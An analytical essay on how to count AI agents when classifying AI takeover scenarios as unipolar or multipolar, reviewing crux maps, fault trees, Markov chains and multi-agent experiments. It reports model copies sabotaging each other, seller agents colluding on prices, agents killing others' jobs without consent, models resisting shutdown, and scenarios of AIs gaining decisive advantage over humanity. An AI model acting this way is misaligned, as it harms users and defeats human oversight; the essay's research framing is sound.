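Counting each model as one agent is simple, but it treats a fight between copies of the same model as involving only one agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

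Counting running copies gives three, which fits better, but it isn't obvious what counts as a copy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses three candidates: the hardware that runs the model, the model as it runs on a single conversation, and the thread of the conversation, which can continue even if the company switches models partway. One conversation can move between chips and one chip can handle several conversations, so the three candidates give different totals. Copying can also increase the number of programs without adding a new side.

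In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues study teams as units and define an "AI organization" as a group of AI agents collaborating toward a common goal. Treating teams as units suits a software project with a fixed staff. In a longer scenario, teams might form and dissolve with every task, so the count could change hourly for reasons unrelated to power.

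Counting each project as one agent matches how people already treat companies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a well-established view in philosophy that a corporation is an agent in its own right and more than the sum of its members. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) has a chapter on agents "under singular governance", a category that depends on who governs the agents, regardless of their number. But a takeover scenario is about losing that governance. Once Alder no longer controls its copies, they might act together, split into factions or side with Birch's copies, and "one project" would describe none of these outcomes.

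### Counting by goals or by behaviour

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a different unit for legal purposes, an entity with its own coherent set of goals. It illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, so the law has to punish both as if they were one agent.

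The same reasoning applies to switching an AI off. If all copies of a model share their goals, the agent loses little when one conversation ends, because the other copies carry on. But if each copy cares only about its own task, ending the conversation ends the agent. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that no other copy existed.

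Under this rule, the pact between Alder and Birch might involve two agents if each company's copies share a set of goals, or 2,000 if each copy's only goal is to complete its own assignment. It would involve one agent only if the pact changed the AIs' goals. The number is hard to determine because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

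*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent to the extent that treating it as one, with its own goals, correctly predicts what it does. This avoids having to identify each member's goals. The paper simulates five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. It then changes citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tries to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as a single agent. The baseline prediction is that nothing changes.

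| How each country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9% higher |

A country was therefore close to being one agent under the first two voting systems and not under the third. By this test, a binding pact isn't enough to turn Alder and Birch into one agent. A forecaster could probably treat the alliance as a single actor if the two settle joint decisions by a stable procedure, but would do better to keep modelling two actors if they toss a coin to choose who decides. The test gives a degree of unity rather than a whole number of agents, so its results are hard to fit into a taxonomy with two categories.

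### Defining multipolarity by conflict

In an online discussion of AI takeoff, one participant suggested avoiding the counting problem by calling a scenario multipolar if conflict between the AIs is a significant possibility. This participant reasoned that people care about polarity because they worry about conflict and failed cooperation. The other participant had been using "multipolar" for any agents with nontrivially different values, but acknowledged that this definition has a weakness, because the United States has 330 million people with different values and even one person has conflicting emotions.

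The conflict-based definition handles such cases well. It counts a thousand copies that would never fight each other as one pole, and three copies that sabotage each other as more than one. However, it makes one of the most important claims about polarity, that multipolar worlds are more prone to conflict, impossible to test. The claim is true by definition, because a world with no possibility of conflict wouldn't count as multipolar. Two analysts who agreed on every present fact could also label a scenario differently because they disagreed about the chance of a future war.

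The definition also misses harm that comes from too little conflict. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. If conflict between the sellers was never likely, the market counts as unipolar under the definition, yet a regulator who wants to restore competition needs to know there are several sellers.

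### Agreements that nobody can break

A reader commenting on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper describes another way for many agents to become one. AIs might be able to make agreements that they cannot break, and might then behave like a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. The commenter expects this compromise to be a Pareto optimum, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse. Which optimum they choose would depend partly on how powerful each AI was before the agreement.

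Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs would bargain, because each would have private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The weaker AI also couldn't trust the stronger one, which would still gain by attacking after receiving concessions. An unbreakable agreement would solve the trust problem but not the private information problem. They allow that a leader might keep its word if there were enough to gain from trade, and say this would favour a *multipolar* outcome. If the agreement were unbreakable, the commenter would presumably call the same outcome unipolar.

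The label "multipolar" suggests that people could still play the AIs off against each other, which an unbreakable pact might prevent. The label "unipolar" doesn't show whose goals survive in the compromise, a problem that arises with any merger. The commenter's description also fits only an agreement that covers everything important. AIs that agree only on weapons would still compete over energy and computing power. A third AI that appears a year later would not be a party to the agreement.

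### Ten percent aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for multipolar outcomes starts with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, here meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if many survive, about 10% will be friendly and can advocate for humanity. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

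How much this helps depends on how many friendly AGIs humanity needs and on whether each AGI turns out friendly independently of the others. The table gives the probability of reaching the required number.

| AGIs | Friendly ones needed | If each one's values are independent | If all turn out the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 98% | 10% |
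| 100 | 20 | 0.2% | 10% |

With many independent AGIs, the friendly share will almost certainly be close to 10%. That is enough to protect people if the required share is 5%, but not if it is 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" but don't say how large it is.

The last column assumes that the AGIs' values are perfectly correlated, in which case extra AGIs do not raise the chance that at least one is friendly. The counting rule therefore directly affects the safety argument. Alder's 1,000 copies are probably much closer to one independent draw than to 1,000, so the whole pact contains perhaps two draws, or fewer if both companies trained their models in the same way. The commenter who raised unbreakable bargains also doubted that a world would contain one friendly AGI and nine unfriendly ones, expecting success to be either very rare or very common. In an intermediate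 case, with a 50% chance that all ten AGIs turn out the same way and a 50% chance that their values are independent, the probability of at least one friendly AGI is about 38%.

Current AI agents tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model simultaneously on a shared programming project, 18 of them created a branch with the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why an average can be misleading when agents behave this way. In one of its tests, each agent in 24 groups of nine could request option A, request option B, or wait. A group needed at least six requests for A and two for B to finish all eight of its jobs. When everyone in a group saw the same random number, 160 of the 216 agents chose A. The researchers then redistributed the same set of numbers so that each member of a group saw a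 different one. This time 158 agents chose A, but choices within groups were now mixed enough for nine groups to finish all their jobs. Similarly, an average rate of alignment doesn't show whether a particular group will contain an aligned member.

These are similarities in behaviour, though, and mostly between copies. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and from different developers to vary more. Deliberately making AGIs more varied would help the argument for multipolarity, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it could also make them harder to align by the same method.

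It is also uncertain whether humans could have influence through coalitions. The participant who proposed the conflict-based definition expects AIs to cooperate with each other too well for humans to exploit their differences. The other participant replied that people could forbid such cooperation and rely on some AIs to report the rest, much as a dictator relies on informers, but didn't expect this to keep humans in control for very long.

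Then there is the risk of lasting war between AGIs, in which humanity could die as a bystander. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer multipolar outcomes only on balance, and accept that a high enough risk of persistent conflict would make a one-time gamble on a single AGI safer. Take the most favourable ten-AGI case in the table, in which humanity starts with a 65% chance, and add a 2% chance each year that a war kills everyone. After *n* years, the chance of survival is

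0.65 × 0.98ⁿ.

This falls below 10%, the chance with a single AGI, after about 93 years, or after almost 1,900 years if the annual risk is 0.1%. The argument for multipolarity therefore depends heavily on whether AGIs would eventually settle their conflicts. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, by contrast, emphasises the danger of a single dominant AI, which would have to be perfectly aligned at the first attempt.

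### Three ways for groups to fail

War isn't the only way in which having several agents can go wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as Anthropic's sellers did.

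They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, security weaknesses, and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds risks from agents leaving a system, so a fall in the number of agents can itself be a hazard.

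Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each AI with the person it works for doesn't prevent conflict if those people have diverging interests. The thought experiment is therefore ambiguous about alignment, since ten AGIs could each be perfectly loyal to a different government and still fight a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein need AGIs aligned with humanity as a whole, which is more demanding than what developers usually aim for when they build an assistant for a customer.

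### A team against a single agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested miscoordination by giving the same job to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so even a program that treated only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would cost $1,445 per patient.

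Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, was 59 percentage points lower than the share the model caught working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and the gaps for the other four models ranged from 12 to 17.

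Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause on the sepsis task. Coders concentrated on their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it if they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to four. The same behaviours explained much less on the news task.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. That team still had nine agents, so the number alone can't have caused the gap. The comparison also changes the amount of work per agent, since the single agent built the whole program while each coder in the team built one-eighth of it. Because all nine shared a goal,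 someone who counts agents by their goals could say that both versions contained only one agent.

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents with different goals. It compares a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has their own agent. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three developers, usually with 20 runs per scenario. In every setting, the group did better with the coordinator.

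The gap was largest when four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams that could exchange messages. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the number of agents rose from four to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

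Agents at a fully booked clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone displaced. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 57% of cases as a team and 93% as a coordinator. When a single call contained all the facts, the success rates were 93% and 97%. For that model, most of the disadvantage of having many agents came from the facts being spread across calls.

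Better rules could reverse the result. The researchers told every clinic agent not to steer urgent patients to alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these rules, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the ordinary coordinator. In the computing setting, teams of four or eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader with instructions to rank jobs by value, but the largest teams did not.

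### What the experiments can say about catastrophe

Both studies measure the drawbacks of having several agents but not the main benefit that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein claim. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument depends on the possibility that a single powerful AI would be hostile, whereas the single agent in the experiments is a cooperative commercial model. A direct test might compare one coordinator that has a 10% chance of being a saboteur with ten agents that each have a 10% chance, and vary the correlation among the ten. Neither study did this, so their results don't show that a world with one superintelligence would be safer.

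The stakes and scale are also very different. No agent could permanently destroy a rival or take over a country, and the largest team had 52 members. The size of the gap also varied too much by model and task to extrapolate it to superintelligence. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the same model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also supports the more general finding that a group of well-behaved agents can behave badly, using real cases rather than laboratory experiments. It adds that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. This could matter in a unipolar scenario too, since one dominant AI might run thousands of copies.

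The remedies are harder to transfer. A company can put one agent in charge of safety because it controls the whole team, but Paliskara and colleagues caution that a leader may not be available in systems that arise on their own. Rival states or companies might have no one with authority over all their AIs. If Alder and Birch created such an authority, an analyst who counts projects would still count two agents, while one who counts coalitions would count one.

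## Adding changes in number to crux maps

A crux map is a diagram of the questions a debate depends on and how their answers affect one another. It helps people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe find the earlier question they disagree on. Anyone who adds polarity to a crux map also has to choose a rule for counting agents.

Each question in a crux map is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first changes the probability of the second. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI abilities will jump suddenly. The forecaster also gives a 20% chance that several developers will have comparable systems if there is a jump, and a 70% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of several comparable systems is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but rules out a jump would answer 70%. They should discuss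 the probability of a jump, because their disagreement comes entirely from that estimate.

### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built a detailed crux map of AI catastrophe, extending an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Davidmanheim began publishing the map as a series of posts in July 2021, in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

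The map starts from questions about hardware, neuroscience and historical analogies. These lead to questions about when and how people will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Later nodes cover how fast AI improves after that and whether safety research succeeds, and the last nodes are the ways things could go wrong. The team's long-term plan was to attach experts' probabilities to the nodes. A computer would then draw random answers using those probabilities thousands of times and count how often each kind of failure occurred.

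An arrow in this map represents evidence, but not necessarily a cause. For example, someone who expects HLMI soon should also expect that few scientific breakthroughs remain, so an arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of remaining breakthroughs, even though the date doesn't cause the number.

### Where polarity enters

Polarity first comes up in the module "HLMI is Distributed", which covers whether HLMI would by default be spread around the world or confined to one or a few leading projects. ("By default" excludes a deliberate concentration of research like the Manhattan Project, which the team planned to cover elsewhere.) A sudden jump in ability favours concentration, because one project would presumably make the jump before the others. High fixed costs, secrecy and large gains from extra hardware also favour it. HLMI is more likely to be distributed if imitation is easier than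 invention, or if AIs can readily trade improvements with each other.

This module is an awkward record of the starting number of agents for two reasons. First, "one or a few" groups a lone project with three close rivals, even though most taxonomies would call the rivals multipolar. Second, one factor favouring concentration is that leading projects may eliminate or absorb laggards. That changes the number of agents, so the node for the starting number also includes some later changes.

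The module on decisive strategic advantage (DSA) comes later and has three routes:

- The first HLMI gains the advantage before it has any competitors.
- One HLMI among several gains it over the others as well as over everyone else.
- Several HLMIs form a coalition that gains it together.

All three depend on whether HLMI is distributed, how fast the economy grows after HLMI, and whether governments, laws or rival AI projects stop the leader.

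The team was very unsure how large a lead would have to be, so it included a deliberately demanding test of whether a project could come to produce more than half of world output through growth alone during its lead. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the world economy and doubles in size every month while the rest doesn't grow. It would pass the halfway mark after log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 months, so a nine-month lead is enough by this test but a three-month lead isn't.

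The map then divides catastrophes by whether anyone gains a DSA.

| Failure mode | Who gains a DSA | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | A project or coalition | The holder's goals are bad for humanity, either because the AI is misaligned or because the people directing it are |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Nobody | Many AIs pursue poor substitutes for what people want |
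| Correlated automation failure | Nobody | Many influence-seeking AIs take power from humans |
| Extreme Moloch | Nobody | People use AI to compete until they have destroyed most of what they value |

Polarity therefore appears at two moments, when HLMI arrives and when someone does or doesn't gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A path from "distributed" to "one HLMI among several gains a DSA" is a many-one sequence, which the map can already represent. But all three routes to a DSA then lead into the same failure mode, so the final probabilities alone don't distinguish a lone AI from a coalition of ten.

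The boundary between the failure modes also depends on the counting rule. In a correlated automation failure, many AIs take power "collectively". If Alder's and Birch's systems did this under their unbreakable pact, they would be a coalition with a DSA, and the case would move to the top row of the table. If they took the same actions without a pact, it would stay in the third row.

### Where the map stops

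MTAIR does not model catastrophe itself in detail, because it could happen in so many ways. The final nodes are points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. In a correlated automation failure, the AIs may go on competing for power among themselves, but the map has no node for who wins. This suits a project meant to help people prevent catastrophe, but anyone who wants to label the end state has to extend the map.

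The team stated several other limits. The map's logic is more binary than the team thought justified, and the failure modes are less separate than they look in the diagram. The map ignores the possibility that humans lose control and then recover it. It also leaves out worlds in which only some AIs are aligned, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for multipolarity depends on such worlds. The team referred readers to Clarke and Martin's taxonomy for more detail on takeover scenarios.

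The probabilities were even further from ready. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a later post in the series, explains that experts would first have to agree on what the questions meant, because asking when HLMI will arrive is of little use if each respondent has a different idea of HLMI. The team therefore began with an exercise in which people sort cards bearing AI terms into groups and explain their choices, but had tried it only internally. The post describes long-term forecasts about AI as extremely unreliable and suggests including that unreliability in the model as a separate uncertainty. It also acknowledges that the map might prove more valuable than the numbers.

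"Unipolar" would be a good term for the card exercise, which could show which moment each expert has in mind.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

An earlier diagram shows less about polarity. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method engineers developed for systems such as nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means every event below it has to happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

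In their tree, an artificial superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone creates an AI that can begin the process.
3. Containment fails, so a superintelligence gains a DSA.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

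The tree has no branch for the number of agents. Barrett and Baum write that the process results in "one or more" superintelligences, and the rest of the tree is the same for one or several. A world where one system beats its rivals follows the same path as a world where a group of systems takes over together.

The number of AIs does affect one safety measure, which Barrett and Baum call "AI enforcement": one or more AIs prevent others from gaining a DSA. They note that the earliest AIs might gain a lasting advantage, in which case designers would have to build those AIs as enforcers. This measure requires at least two AIs, so a tree with a polarity node could disable it in worlds with only one. The same node would probably also have to raise the chance of a containment failure when there are more AIs to contain.

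The tree does include a simple division by time. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to making goals safe and five ways for each to fail, and each failure can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement. The division by time doubles the number of nodes from 15 to 30, and research funding could affect each one differently. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to the nodes.

Their way of handling uncertain structure would also be useful for polarity. When they don't know whether two safety measures are both necessary or either is enough, they draw a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. A modeller who isn't sure whether a coalition counts as one agent could likewise run the model under both rules and weight the results by probability.

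### Asking the same question at each stage

Either diagram could be extended to cover changes in number. The simplest way is to ask "one or many?" at the start, at the decisive moment and at the end, and to draw an arrow from each answer to the next. Each arrow needs transition probabilities, the chances that a scenario with one answer at this stage will have a given answer at the next.

This is a Markov chain, which Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes for modelling how AI failures spread through a process with several steps. If *X*ₜ is the state at stage *t*, the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

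pᵢⱼ = Pr(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *j* | *X*ₜ = *i*),

and the probabilities of all the moves out of a state, including staying put, add up to 1. Perrier's states are conditions such as normal operation, partial failure and major failure. Here they are "one" and "many".

Repeating the question at each stage also avoids loops, which MTAIR's map doesn't allow. Competition may push developers to absorb each other, and having fewer developers then changes the competition. An undated map would need arrows in both directions between competition and the number of agents. With dated nodes, competition at the first stage affects the number of agents at the second, which then affects competition at that stage.

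The numbers in the following example are invented. There is a 20% chance that the scenario starts with one agent and an 80% chance that it starts with many. The transition probabilities are:

| Period | Many becomes one | One becomes many |
|---|---|---|
| Start to decisive moment | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Decisive moment to end | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A scenario can have one agent at the decisive moment either because it started with one and kept it, or because it started with many and lost all but one:

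0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The same reasoning gives the probability of one agent at the end:

0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.481.

A forecaster with these beliefs could therefore put the chance of a "unipolar" scenario at 20%, 42% or about 48%, depending on which moment the forecast is about. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of that sequence.

| Start | Decisive moment | End | Probability | Does the label change? |
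|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One | 14.4% | No |
| One | One | Many | 3.6% | Yes |
| One | Many | One | 0.5% | Yes |
| One | Many | Many | 1.5% | Yes |
| Many | One | One | 19.2% | Yes |
| Many | One | Many | 4.8% | Yes |
| Many | Many | One | 14.0% | Yes |
| Many | Many | Many | 42.0% | No |

The label changes in six sequences, which have a total probability of 43.6%. In these sequences, any single label would be wrong for at least one of the three stages.

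### What the extra nodes are good for

A Bayesian network is a crux map with a full set of probabilities, and a Markov chain is a simple one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. It describes several kinds of analysis that a finished network allows, two of which are easy to try on the invented chain.

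Readers can use these probabilities to reason backwards from an outcome. If the scenario ends with one agent, the chance that it started with many is (0.192 + 0.140) / 0.481, or about 69%, and the chance that humans lost control to many agents before one of them won is about 30%. Someone who read "unipolar" in a list of outcomes and planned for a single AI from the beginning would therefore be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

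The other is to change one number and see how much the results move. If a government could reduce the chance of early consolidation from 0.3 to 0.2, the probability of one agent at the decisive moment would fall from 42% to 34%. The probability of one agent at the end would fall about half as much, from 48% to 44%, because some of the scenarios that avoided early consolidation would consolidate later.

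The starting number of agents has even less effect on the final number. If the chance of starting with one agent were 60% instead of 20%, the chance of ending with one would rise only from 48% to 61%, so a 40-point disagreement about the start would become a 13-point disagreement about the end. This result depends on the invented numbers. If the number of agents hardly ever changed, almost all of the disagreement would remain. To defend labelling by the start, a forecaster would therefore need to argue that the transition probabilities are low.

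### What the chain forgets

A Markov chain predicts the next state from the present state alone. An agent that never had a rival, an agent that conquered its rivals and an agent that formed by merger all count as "one" at the decisive moment, so each has the same 20% chance of becoming many.

That is hard to believe. A merged agent might contain parts with different goals, which would make it more likely to split. Suppose half of the early consolidations are mergers and half are conquests, that a merged agent later splits with probability 45%, and that any other lone agent does so with probability 10%. The average chance of a split is still 20%, and the chance of one agent at the end is still 48%. But a forecaster who used the simple chain after seeing a merger would put the chance of a split at 20% when it was 45%.

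A modeller can correct this by splitting "one" into three states: one from the start, one by merger and one by conquest. The chain then needs nine numbers instead of five. It would still not record *which* systems had merged. For that, the modeller would need the groups described earlier for recording whole sequences.

The chain also leaves out causes that the two transitions share. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of very fast AI progress. Fast progress raises the chance of early consolidation to 0.5 and of late consolidation to 0.45, while slow progress lowers them to 0.2 and 0.15. The averages are 0.3 and 0.25, as before. A world that starts with many agents and still has many at the decisive moment has probably had slow progress, so its chance of consolidating later is about 22%, somewhat below the chain's 25%. Adding arrows from a node for the speed of progress to both transitions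 would fix this, and MTAIR's map already has such a node.

The chain also leaves out time. Its stages are events in a story, and the gap between them could be a month or a decade. A longer gap leaves more time for consolidation, so one fixed probability can't suit both. Perrier mentions a version of the chain that uses continuous rates instead of fixed steps, which would help, but only if someone could estimate how long each stage lasts. The decisive moment might also arrive because one agent had pulled ahead, in which case its date and the number of agents are not independent.

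The chain also cannot represent a slow-rolling catastrophe with no decisive moment unless the modeller replaces the middle stage with a date or a period.

### The state of the method in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on AI risk modelling offers tools for most of these problems but not much data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as combining a map of the steps from a hazard to a harm with estimates of how likely and how severe each step is. It finds that researchers mostly do one or the other. Barrett and Baum's tree, for example, has the steps but not the estimates. MTAIR's published map is much the same.

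They also compare four types of diagram. Fault trees work backwards from a disaster, and event trees work forwards from a first event, usually through yes-or-no branches. Bayesian networks are better at showing how several factors combine, and Markov chains suit processes in which each step depends on the last. The eight sequences in the example could be drawn as an event tree, which would be easier to read than a network but would become unwieldy with more stages.

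*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no agreement on which format suits which risk. The paper concentrates on misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control. It describes most current models as snapshots of one likely pathway. Adding dated nodes is technically feasible but greatly increases the number of estimates and the uncertainty.

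Adding parameters creates work beyond making more estimates, because the estimates can depend on each other. Someone who is wrong about how often AIs merge early on is probably wrong in the same direction about later mergers. The workshop paper points out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. The simple polarity chain has five parameters and therefore ten pairs, while the version that separates mergers from conquests has 36. Most modellers assume that all the correlations are zero, which the paper considers rarely justified.

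Rival superintelligences have never merged, so a modeller has no direct precedent for estimating any of this. Where data are missing, Perrier suggests using a "lookalike distribution", borrowed from a similar process and corrected as real data arrive. For polarity, a modeller might count how often several great powers gave way to one in Wilkinson's ten-year records of the ancient Near East. Perrier also suggests allowing for a small chance that AI behaves quite unlike the precedent. If the precedent gave a 5% chance of consolidation per stage, and there were a 10% chance that the precedent didn't apply and the true figure was 80%, the combined estimate would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%. Nearly two-thirds of that would come from the guess about how AI might differ rather than from the historical data.

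Expert judgement is the other source. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. An estimate of 0.3 with the weight of ten cases counts as three consolidations in ten. If ten real cases then included five consolidations, the estimate would move to 8/20, or 0.4. Cyberattacks happen often enough for this kind of updating but AI takeovers don't, so for polarity the expert's first guess would probably remain the final estimate.

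Researchers are also trying to make the guesses easier to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes interviews in which 21 AI experts helped produce small Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. Such questions suit a staged map well because its transition probabilities are already conditional forecasts, such as the probability that one developer will dominate by 2030 if three are within two months of each other in 2028. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, including Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Meyer reports that this takes minutes instead of weeks, though the extraction is imperfect. If a text describes a scenario as "multipolar" without saying when, the network will presumably contain an undated polarity node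 unless someone notices the omission and asks for a date.

A finished map still can't be checked against reality. The workshop paper notes that these catastrophes haven't happened, and that loss of control lacks even historical analogues. It suggests building several models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share, even when their probabilities differ. If a second forecaster gives a 50% chance of starting with one agent, a 0.5 chance of early consolidation and a 0.05 chance of an early split, the probability of one agent at the decisive moment is 72.5%, far above the first forecaster's 42%. Yet both would find that cutting early consolidation by a third lowers the figure by about eight points, while doubling early splits lowers it by only two or three, so they could still agree on where to intervene.

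Modellers who want fewer dated nodes have two alternatives, according to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper. They can keep a simple static map and replace it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up. Or they can use agent-based models, in which changes in number result from rules for individual agents, so nobody has to estimate each transition directly.

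## Simulating populations of agents that merge, split, enter and leave

In an agent-based simulation, each agent follows a few rules and a computer records what happens. To study whether six AIs will become one, a modeller writes rules for when two AIs merge or fight, runs the program and counts how many are left. Many existing simulations can't do this because their designers fixed the number of agents in advance.

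### Closed and open systems

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods AI agents use to predict each other's behaviour in settings such as poker and robot soccer. Almost all the work it covers assumes a *closed* system, in which every agent starts at the same time and the number of agents never changes. In an *open* system, agents can enter or leave at any time and may not tell the others.

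Simulating a fixed population is sometimes reasonable. Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, accept it when arrivals and departures are rare on the timescale of the process being studied. That condition is harder to meet in a large system. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving on any day, the chance that all of them remain after 30 days is 74% for ten agents and practically zero for a thousand.

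Assuming a fixed population can also change the result. In Hendrickx and Martin's model, each agent holds a number, which could stand for an opinion. Random pairs meet, and both agents adopt the average of their numbers. If no agent is replaced, everyone eventually agrees. But if there are 25 agents and 5% of events replace an agent with a newcomer instead, then by the paper's formula, disagreement (measured as variance) settles at about 5% of the level among newcomers.

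Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of openness:

- *Agent openness*: agents join or leave.
- *Task openness*: the jobs that agents could do appear or disappear.
- *Type openness*: the agents themselves change, for example by gaining abilities. Some researchers call this "frame openness" and include changes in goals.

A merger between two AIs involves both agent openness and type openness, because it leaves one fewer agent and gives the remaining agent new goals and abilities. Retraining an AI could change its goals without changing the number of agents.

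*Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) measures a model's openness by how much a modeller would have to change to add or remove an agent. In its example of trains that share a tunnel, the controller has a separate state for each train it might let through, so adding a train means rewriting the controller too. AI scenarios can have the same problem. Suppose a scenario with two companies, Alder and Birch, has the rule "Alder attacks Birch if Birch falls behind". That rule doesn't cover a third company that enters later. A rule such as "any agent attacks a rival with less than half its power" would apply to the new company without being rewritten.

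### Keeping track of who is present

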